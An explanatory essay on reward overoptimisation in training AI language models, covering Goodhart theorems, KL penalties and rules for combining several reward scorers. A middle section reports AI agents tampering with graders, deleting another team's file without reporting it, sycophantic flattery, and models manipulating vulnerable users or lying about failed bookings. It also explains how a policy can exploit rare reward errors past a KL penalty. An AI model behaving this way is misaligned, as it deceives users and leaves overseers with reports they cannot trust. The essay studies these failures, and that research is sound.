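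For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selectivity from the correlation ρ between proxy and goal across all options. Keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At ρ = 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or about the best of seven candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. (Picking at random from a top fraction, instead of taking the very best option, is called quantilisation.) Heavy tails in the error do little harm if the goal's own tail is heavier still, because an enormous score is then more likely to come from an enormously good outcome.

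They also simulate a recommender system in which each item shifts the user's taste a little, while the designers' test measure underestimates the shift. Across candidate algorithms, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But out of 100,000 candidates, the one that does best on the measure has a true score of only 986, while the highest true score is 56,539.

### When errors depend on quality

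Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. That assumption is implausible for a reward that combines many people's values. In the college-admissions example, the pooled reward undervalues the information that a minority badly needs.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that optimising an imperfect reward can do unlimited harm when the reward's error is not independent of the true goal. In their example, the error has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes. Very high scores are therefore most likely to come from the worst outcomes, so the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. A developer who checked only the average size of the errors at each level of the goal would not detect the problem.

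Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence in more detail. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, the expected goal changes in proportion to the proxy, at a rate of

[Var(goal) + Cov(goal, error)] / Var(proxy)

If the goal varies more than the error, this rate is positive whatever the covariance, so raising the proxy always improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. Without their condition on the variances, the rate can be negative. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the rate is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. Light tails therefore don't guarantee safety when the errors are large and negatively correlated with the goal.

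The heavy-tailed example is built so that large errors go with poor outcomes, and optimising the proxy drives the goal down to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Errors of a given size are then likely only at worse outcomes, so the search has to go to worse outcomes to reach the same score. This is a single artificial case, but it suggests that developers can't judge a reward by its tails without also knowing which outcomes have the large errors.

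Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal as a direction for future work. Whether a plain average helps also depends on the tails of the errors. With normal errors, averaging five scorers whose errors are independent raises the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 100 answers from 1.77 to 2.29. With the rare bonuses, averaging divides the size of each bonus by five but makes answers with a bonus about five times as common. If a fifth of a bonus is still enough for an answer to be chosen, averaging alone lowers the expected quality from 2.27 to 1.52. The disagreement penalty is meant to catch errors of this kind.

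### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its answers are no better than that model's.

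The policy does this by exploiting enormous errors very rarely. Suppose the reference model gives answers with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and these extreme rewards come from errors unrelated to quality. A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This adds more than 10 points to its average reward, whatever t is. At t = 1,000, the policy exploits the reward model in 1% of its answers and its KL distance is about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it does so in one answer in 100,000 and the distance is about 0.0003. Increasing t can make the penalty as small as one likes without losing the 10 points, so raising β doesn't remove the incentive.

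If the reward were light-tailed, with a probability of e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same policy would instead be at a distance of about 10 in both cases, the same distance as a best-of-60,000 search. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

The catastrophic result from Kwa and colleagues shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. If developers penalise KL distance at a fixed rate, Kwa and colleagues think reward and distance will more likely both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL distance near a target. Once the reward is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the limit by giving up some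 quality in its ordinary answers.

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they examined two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the small units of text that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed, but its scores for Llama's texts, a more realistic test, looked light-tailed.

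They then searched automatically for strings that Starling would overrate. The best string found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 units of KL distance but raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Larger or more recent reward models could behave differently.

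Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But they vary more than quality does, so nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers, and searching hard for a high score leads to one of those.

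### The curve that rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of overoptimisation, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores, which they treated as the true quality of the answers.

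The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score fitted two simple formulas:

best-of-K: d · (g − h·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (g − h·log d)

The constants g and h differ between the methods and between reward models. Roughly, g measures the early benefit of optimisation and h measures how quickly that benefit shrinks as optimisation continues. For best-of-K, the gold score peaks at d = g/(2h) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

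As reward models got larger, h fell smoothly enough to be predicted. Under reinforcement learning g hardly changed with reward model size, so the gold score peaked later and higher with a larger reward model. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Enlarging the policy, the language model being trained, from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL distance at which its gold score peaked. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better.

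At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with the KL penalty as without it, so adding the penalty was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They connect the two constants to the mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. Independent normal errors would make the gold score grow more slowly than the proxy score but would never make it fall, so they link g to regressional Goodhart and attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length and keep favouring it after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they think dependence between error and quality explains the fall. The two explanations are compatible,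 because answers that push one feature to an extreme may be both overrated and bad.

If the main problem is that the policy leaves the range of the training data, collecting new comparisons during training should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add h · d · log k to the final gold score. They derived this from their formula and did not test it. The extra rounds also would not change the regressional part of the error.

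The gold model was also easier to approximate than people are, because its judgements were always consistent and it belonged to the same model family as the proxies. The experiment left out the further error that arises when annotators' choices differ from what they want.

### How often current models cheat

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that the trends they found might break down once models could. Newer models are capable of deliberate manipulation. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that write the expected answers to automated tests into their code or tamper with the tests, including some that reason explicitly about how to fool the grader. It cites the researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking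 episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning.

Reward hacking is far more common in some models than in others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For reward hacking, the tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's figures for the Claude and Grok models and for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

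| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists several kinds of behaviour that the test counts as cheating, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

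The low rates at the top of the table show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model. But they are not zero, and a rate of 0.8% would mean about eight cheating runs per thousand if it carried over to everyday work.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cybersecurity tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which all five frontier models took banned shortcuts. When the testers asked about the behaviour afterwards, fewer than half of the models' answers described it as wrong. The institute used an automated monitor to search records of the models' reasoning and actions for cheating. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

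These tests measure how trained agents behave, but they don't show how much of that behaviour came from optimising a flawed reward. They look for actions that break a rule or defeat the purpose of a task. An AI system can exploit a reward based on people's approval without breaking any rule, for instance by flattering them. Gray Swan measures sycophancy in a separate benchmark.

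## What happened when mass approval was the reward?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Part of the reward used to train the new version measured how much users liked its answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the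 habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's account doesn't include the signals' weights or a test with the ratings signal removed, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that signal.

Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' approval and launched. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The user trial was a weak safeguard because the model had been trained partly on approval, and the trial measured approval again.

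In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also pointed out that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

A disagreement penalty across users could have made the flattery worse. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, an answer that a share p of users would approve of has mean m = p and variance v = p(1 − p). Suppose 90% would approve of a flattering answer and 70% of a candid one. On the plain average, the flattering answer leads by 0.20. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.09 from the flattering answer and 0.21 from the candid one, so the lead grows to 0.32. Once most users approve of an answer, winning over the remaining critics both raises m and lowers v.

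The designer could instead penalise disagreement between reward signals, such as user approval and safety. A Meta experiment gives some idea of how that might work. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart emoji. Users did this for about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. The researchers combined this model with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot, trained with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the heart signal. In a live trial, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and 0.3 increased them by 28%.

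The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the chatbot repeatedly ended messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated, so a penalty on the gap between those two signals would have lowered the reward for some popular but unsafe replies. But it would also have lowered the reward for justified refusals, which score high on safety but rarely receive hearts.

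### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A system trained on approval can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up and less of what had earned a thumbs-down, then ran another round with the updated model.

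Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence. It left out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political views.

In those runs, every simulated user would reward such behaviour. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still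 happened when the descriptions didn't say the gameable users were gullible.

An average over all users hides this behaviour, because a model that misbehaves only with the gameable 2% looks fine in 98% of its conversations. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

A disagreement penalty would have had no effect, because only the user who receives an answer rates it, and a single score has no variance. If all the simulated users had rated each answer and only the gameable 2% had approved, m would have been 0.02, too low to reward even without a penalty. The protection here would come from asking other people, but a panel of strangers may also mark down an answer that suits one person's unusual needs, such as the grant information for a low-income student.

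Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and removed those it considered harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. One model trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Both the user and the judge accepted this tactic, so a penalty on disagreement between them would not have applied. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests.

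Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent how most real people give feedback, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and has to learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

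### Competing for an audience's votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) made the majority's choice the training target. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, 20 simulated people with different life stories voted between two messages. The researchers trained the model on the winning message and discarded the loser. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

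The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, it reports 7.5% more engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. Some of these pairs combine results from different training runs. For example, the 4.9% vote gain was Llama's, but the disinformation and populism figures come from a Qwen model that gained only 2.4 points. Each row below describes one model trained with text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the model scored against its untrained version.

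| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Share of messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, though mostly from low levels, and fell in Llama's social media posts. El and Zou repeated the experiments with voters described only by demographic traits such as age and income. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The persuasive gains carried over to real people in the one case the researchers tested, where participants preferred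 the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

Subtracting the penalty λv could not have changed the winner of any of these votes. Every vote for one message is a vote against the other, so if one gets a share p, the other gets 1 − p. Both then have a variance of p(1 − p), so the penalty lowers both scores equally.

The voters also lacked the information to object. One trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, a material the product description did not mention. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so they could not have known this, but a scorer with the product description could have marked the claim down. El and Zou think real users might punish some fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

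### Choosing a model for a crowd-voted ranking

Developers can also optimise for approval by testing several versions of a model and publishing the one that people like best. This is best-of-K selection applied to whole models. Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, asks visitors to compare answers from two anonymous models and turns their votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. (It therefore shares the distortion that affects other scores fitted to pooled comparisons.)

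Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that developers could keep disappointing results unpublished. To see how much luck affected scores, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

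Arena, which runs the ranking, pointed out in reply that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. Singh and colleagues had also simulated private testing and found that it could add about 100 points to the best score, but Arena objected that this number depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

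The size of the advantage also depends on how similar the variants are. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants may benefit from luck only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated.

New votes correct for luck, but not for voters consistently rewarding the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed rival on Arena-style prompts increased from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided those wins.

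Meta's own entry, a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference, gives more direct evidence. It reached second place, while the standard version later ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The customised version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. In a separate analysis of tone, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This is only a correlation, and the positive answers may also have been better in other ways.

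A 64 to 36 split has a variance of 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25, so the voters disagreed about these answers. But as with El and Zou's audiences, the cheerful and neutral answers have the same variance, so the penalty can't favour either. Arena instead estimates how much length, formatting and tone affect the votes and removes those effects from the scores. Correcting for length and formatting lowered the customised Maverick from second place to fifth. This method can correct only for features someone has thought to measure.

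### Approval now and endorsement later

All these systems optimised for approval at the moment of rating, which can differ from what people endorse after they have thought about it or seen the consequences. For example, the traveller who gives a thumbs-up for a booking that doesn't exist would no longer approve after finding out at the airport.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using automated tools that kept the text private. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe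 risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues caution that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI, not just a lapse of judgement. The regrets show that some people changed their minds, but don't show how many would.

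A designer could treat one person's immediate and later ratings as two scorers. Suppose someone rates a flattering answer 10 at first and 2 a month later, and would rate a plainer answer 6 both times. Both answers average 6, so any positive disagreement penalty λ favours the plainer one. But unwelcome advice that the person rates 2 at first and 10 later gets the same penalty as the flattery. If the later judgement is the one that matters, training on it directly makes more sense.

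Later judgements are harder to collect, so developers look for substitutes. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back. Sharma and colleagues found that some users had adopted, and acted on, conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Someone who still believes such a theory a month later may rate the conversation as highly as before, so there would be no disagreement to penalise.

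## What does a penalty on disagreement do to the reward?

Subtracting λ times the variance is one of several rules that make an answer's reward depend on the spread of its scores as well as their average. These rules can rank the same two options differently. In the earlier example, all five scorers give option A a 6, while four give option B a 10 and the fifth gives it a 0. All the rules below score A at 6, because nobody disagrees about it, but their scores for B differ.

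| Rule | Formula | Score of B | A beats B when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 8 | never |
| Variance penalty | m − λv | 8 − 16λ | λ > 0.125 |
| Standard deviation penalty | m − γ√v | 8 − 4γ | γ > 0.5 |
| Worst case | lowest s_i | 0 | always |
| Low quantile | score at share α from the bottom | 0 or 10 | α ≤ 0.2 |
| CVaR | average of the lowest share α of scores | 10 − 2/α, if α is at least 0.2 | α < 0.5 |
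| Soft minimum | −β log[(1/n) Σ exp(−s_i/β)] | between 0 and 8 | β < 5.3 |

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the variance penalty and the worst case. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtracted one standard deviation (γ = 1) instead of using the variance, and also tried the median, which is the quantile at α = 0.5. The median scores B at 10, the same score B would get without the dissenter. It protects against a single mistaken high score, but it also ignores a single person whom the option would harm.

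Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, changes more gradually than a quantile does. At α = 0.4, it averages B's two lowest scores, 0 and 10, to give 5.

### Deriving the soft minimum

The soft minimum links several of the other rules, though it looks the least natural. Hahami and colleagues derive it by imagining an adversary who wants the reward to be low. For n scorers, the derivation has four steps.

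1. The plain mean gives every scorer a weight of 1/n. The adversary may replace these with any weights q₁ to qₙ that are not negative and sum to one. If this were free, the adversary would put all the weight on the lowest scorer, so the adversary must pay β times the KL divergence of the new weights from the equal ones. The adversary therefore minimises

   Σ q_i s_i + β Σ q_i log(n q_i)

2. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one scorer to another cannot lower this total. The derivative with respect to each weight must therefore be the same:

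   s_i + β log(n q_i) + β = one constant for all i

3. Solving for the weights gives

   q_i = exp(−s_i/β) / Σ exp(−s_j/β)

   Every scorer keeps some weight, but lower scores get more.

4. Let Z be the average of exp(−s_j/β) over the scorers. Then log(n q_i) = −s_i/β − log Z, so the adversary's payment is −Σ q_i s_i − β log Z. Adding this to the weighted average Σ q_i s_i cancels the scores and leaves −β log Z, the soft minimum.

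If β is very large, the penalty for reweighting keeps the weights equal, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the weight to the lowest scorer with almost no penalty, and the result is the worst case.

The variance penalty appears between these limits. Write each score as m + d_i, so that the deviations d_i average zero and their squares average v. The soft minimum is then

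m − β log[(1/n) Σ exp(−d_i/β)]

When the deviations are small compared with β, exp(−d_i/β) is close to 1 − d_i/β + d_i²/(2β²). Averaging over the scorers removes the middle term and gives 1 + v/(2β²). Since log(1 + x) is close to x for small x, the soft minimum is approximately

m − v/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula is exact.

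The derivation shows which worst-case assumption corresponds to each rule, but it doesn't prove that a designer should be cautious, because the caution comes entirely from assuming that someone is trying to make the reward low. Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the signs reversed, β log[(1/n) Σ exp(s_i/β)], from a Bayesian argument without an adversary. Under that formula, disagreement raises the reward, and B would score about 9.9 at β = 0.5.

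If a single scorer supplied the reward, the best policy would multiply an answer's probability by a factor of exp(s_i/β) before rescaling. With several scorers and the same β throughout, rewarding the mean score multiplies the probability by the geometric mean of their factors. The soft minimum uses the harmonic mean, which small factors dominate, and the optimistic formula uses the ordinary average, which large factors dominate.

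Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1/(2β), with β taken from the policy's KL penalty, so that developers have one fewer number to tune. But, as they acknowledge, the policy's coefficient limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whereas the β in the formula limits how far the adversary moves the weights. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-K selection, which corresponds to β = 1. In some of their reinforcement learning runs, the policy's KL coefficient was 0.01, which would imply λ = 50. The formula is more convincing as a link between the two rules than as a way to choose λ.

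### When the approximation fails

The approximation needs small deviations, but a disagreement penalty is meant for answers on which the scorers disagree a lot. For option B, the two formulas compare as follows:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Variance penalty | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 7.20 | 7.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 6.00 | 5.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −8.00 | 0.80 |
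| 0.1 | 5 | −72.00 | 0.16 |

At β = 0.5, the variance penalty gives B a score of −8, although nobody scored it below 0. The soft minimum gives B about 0.8, because the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the dissenter's score of 0, which adds about β log 5, or 0.80, to the result. The soft minimum can never fall below the lowest score, because it is a weighted average of the scores plus a term that is never negative.

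The variance penalty can push the reward below every individual score because it treats the scores as normally distributed, and a normal distribution has no lowest value. A normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a variance of 16 includes scores far below zero, but B's actual scores cluster at 10 and 0. Hahami and colleagues plot a similar case, in which eight of ten reward models score a suspect answer highly and two flag it, and the variance penalty again pushes the reward below every score the models gave. One would expect such a split when an answer exploits a flaw that only some of the models have, so the normal approximation is least accurate when the penalty matters most.

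Unlike the variance penalty, the soft minimum also lowers the mean more for a lone low score than for a lone high one. Four scores of 2 and one of 10 have the same variance as four scores of 10 and one of 2, so with λ = 0.1 the variance penalty lowers both means by 1.02. The soft minimum at the matching β of 5 lowers the first mean by 0.73 and the second by 1.31. The term after the variance in its expansion is the average cubed deviation divided by 6β², which raises the result when the outlier is high and lowers it when the outlier is low.

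The difference grows as β gets smaller. The lone 10 raises the mean from 2 to 3.6, and the soft minimum can subtract at most that extra 1.6, however small β is. If the 10 came from a flaw in one scorer, subtracting the 1.6 removes the benefit of exploiting that flaw. For the lone 2, the soft minimum can subtract up to 6.4. The variance penalty with λ = 1 subtracts 10.24 in both cases, so the answer with the lone 10 gets a reward of −6.64 even though every scorer gave it at least 2.

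### Penalising what everyone prefers

Suppose two scorers both give one answer a 1. One of them gives a second answer a 2, and the other gives it a 10. With λ = 0.5, the first answer gets a reward of 1. The second has a mean of 6 and a variance of 16, so its reward is 6 − 0.5 × 16 = −2. With the variance penalty, the first answer gets the higher reward even though both scorers prefer the second.

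Economists have long known about this defect, because investors use the same formula to weigh average return against risk. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retells an example by Maccheroni and colleagues. An investment that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability scores 1.25 when λ = 1. Raising only the best payment, from 4 to 5, lowers the score to about 0.56.

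The cause is visible in how the reward changes when one scorer raises a score slightly. Per point, m − λv changes by

(1/n) · [1 − 2λ(s_i − m)]

This is negative when s_i exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). Above that limit, raising the score adds more to the penalty than to the mean, so the reward falls. With λ = 0.5 the limit is 1 point, and the 10 in the example is 4 points above the mean. Raising a score that is below the mean always increases the reward. The defect therefore appears when someone likes an answer much more than the others do.

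Wang and colleagues explain the problem with a formula in which an adversary reweights the scorers. The variance penalty also corresponds to the adversary reweighting the scorers and being penalised for it, but the adversary's penalty is quadratic and the weights may be negative. For the scores 2 and 10 with λ = 0.5, the adversary's best weights are 2.5 and −1.5, so the second scorer's approval counts against the answer.

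Maccheroni and colleagues fix this by forbidding negative weights. The answer with scores of 2 and 10 then gets 2.5, which beats 1. But an answer with scores of 2 and 4 also gets 2.5, because the adversary puts no weight on the higher scorer in either case. Wang and colleagues avoid this tie by guaranteeing every scorer a minimum positive weight. With a minimum of 5%, scores of 2 and 10 give about 2.8, and scores of 2 and 4 give about 2.5.

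The other rules in the family fare as follows:

- The mean and the soft minimum always prefer an answer that everyone prefers. They also reward an improvement for one scorer if nobody else's score changes. For the soft minimum, raising s_i changes the reward at the rate q_i, which is always positive. At β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the scores 2 and 10 give 2.69.
- The worst case, CVaR and low quantiles never prefer an answer that everyone likes less, but they can ignore improvements for high scorers. The worst case treats scores of 2 and 4 the same as scores of 2 and 10.
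- The standard deviation penalty is safe only if γ is at most 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five scorers. With five scorers and γ = 1, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' setup, it can fail. If four models give an answer a 1 and one gives it a 6, the mean and the standard deviation are both 2 and the reward is 0. An answer that all five score at 0.5 would beat it.

A hard limit on spread doesn't solve the problem either. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) shows that the classic rule of maximising average return subject to a limit on variance also violates monotonicity, the requirement that better results never lower the score. A low enough limit would rule out the answer scored 2 and 10 but allow the answer scored 1 and 1.

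The variance penalty may be defensible when the scorers are a small sample. If two reward models give an answer a 2 and a 10, a third might give it a −4. A normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 4 puts about an 11% chance on a score below 1, so a very cautious designer could reasonably prefer an answer certain to score 1. This defence fails if the two scorers are the only people affected, because there is no third opinion and both prefer the answer scored 2 and 10.

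The variance penalty can also let a scorer with no preference between two answers decide which one wins, through how generously they score both. Suppose two of three scorers each give answer A a 4, while one of them gives answer B a 3 and the other gives it a 6. The third scorer gives both answers the same score. With λ = 0.5, A wins by 4 to 3.56 if that score is 4, but B wins by 2.22 to 2 if it is 10.

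Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, arrive at the soft minimum by ruling out such behaviour. They require that

- raising one scorer's score while the others stay the same always counts as an improvement;
- all scorers count equally;
- small changes in scores do not cause jumps in the result;
- a scorer who is indifferent between two answers does not affect the choice between them;
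- adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking;
- reducing the gap between two scorers without changing their total never makes things worse.

According to Park and colleagues, only one family of rules satisfies all six requirements, apart from relabellings that leave the rankings unchanged. This family is the soft minimum for different values of β, with the mean as a limiting case. The variance penalty fails the first and fourth.

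### Units and zero points

The effect of a given λ depends on the unit of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, so the break-even λ for options A and B falls from 0.125 to 0.0125. The soft minimum has a milder form of this problem, because β is in the same unit as the scores and so must also be multiplied by 10. The γ in the standard deviation penalty and the α in CVaR have no unit and can stay the same. None of this helps if different scorers use different units, so *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) standardises each scorer's scores before taking a soft minimum.

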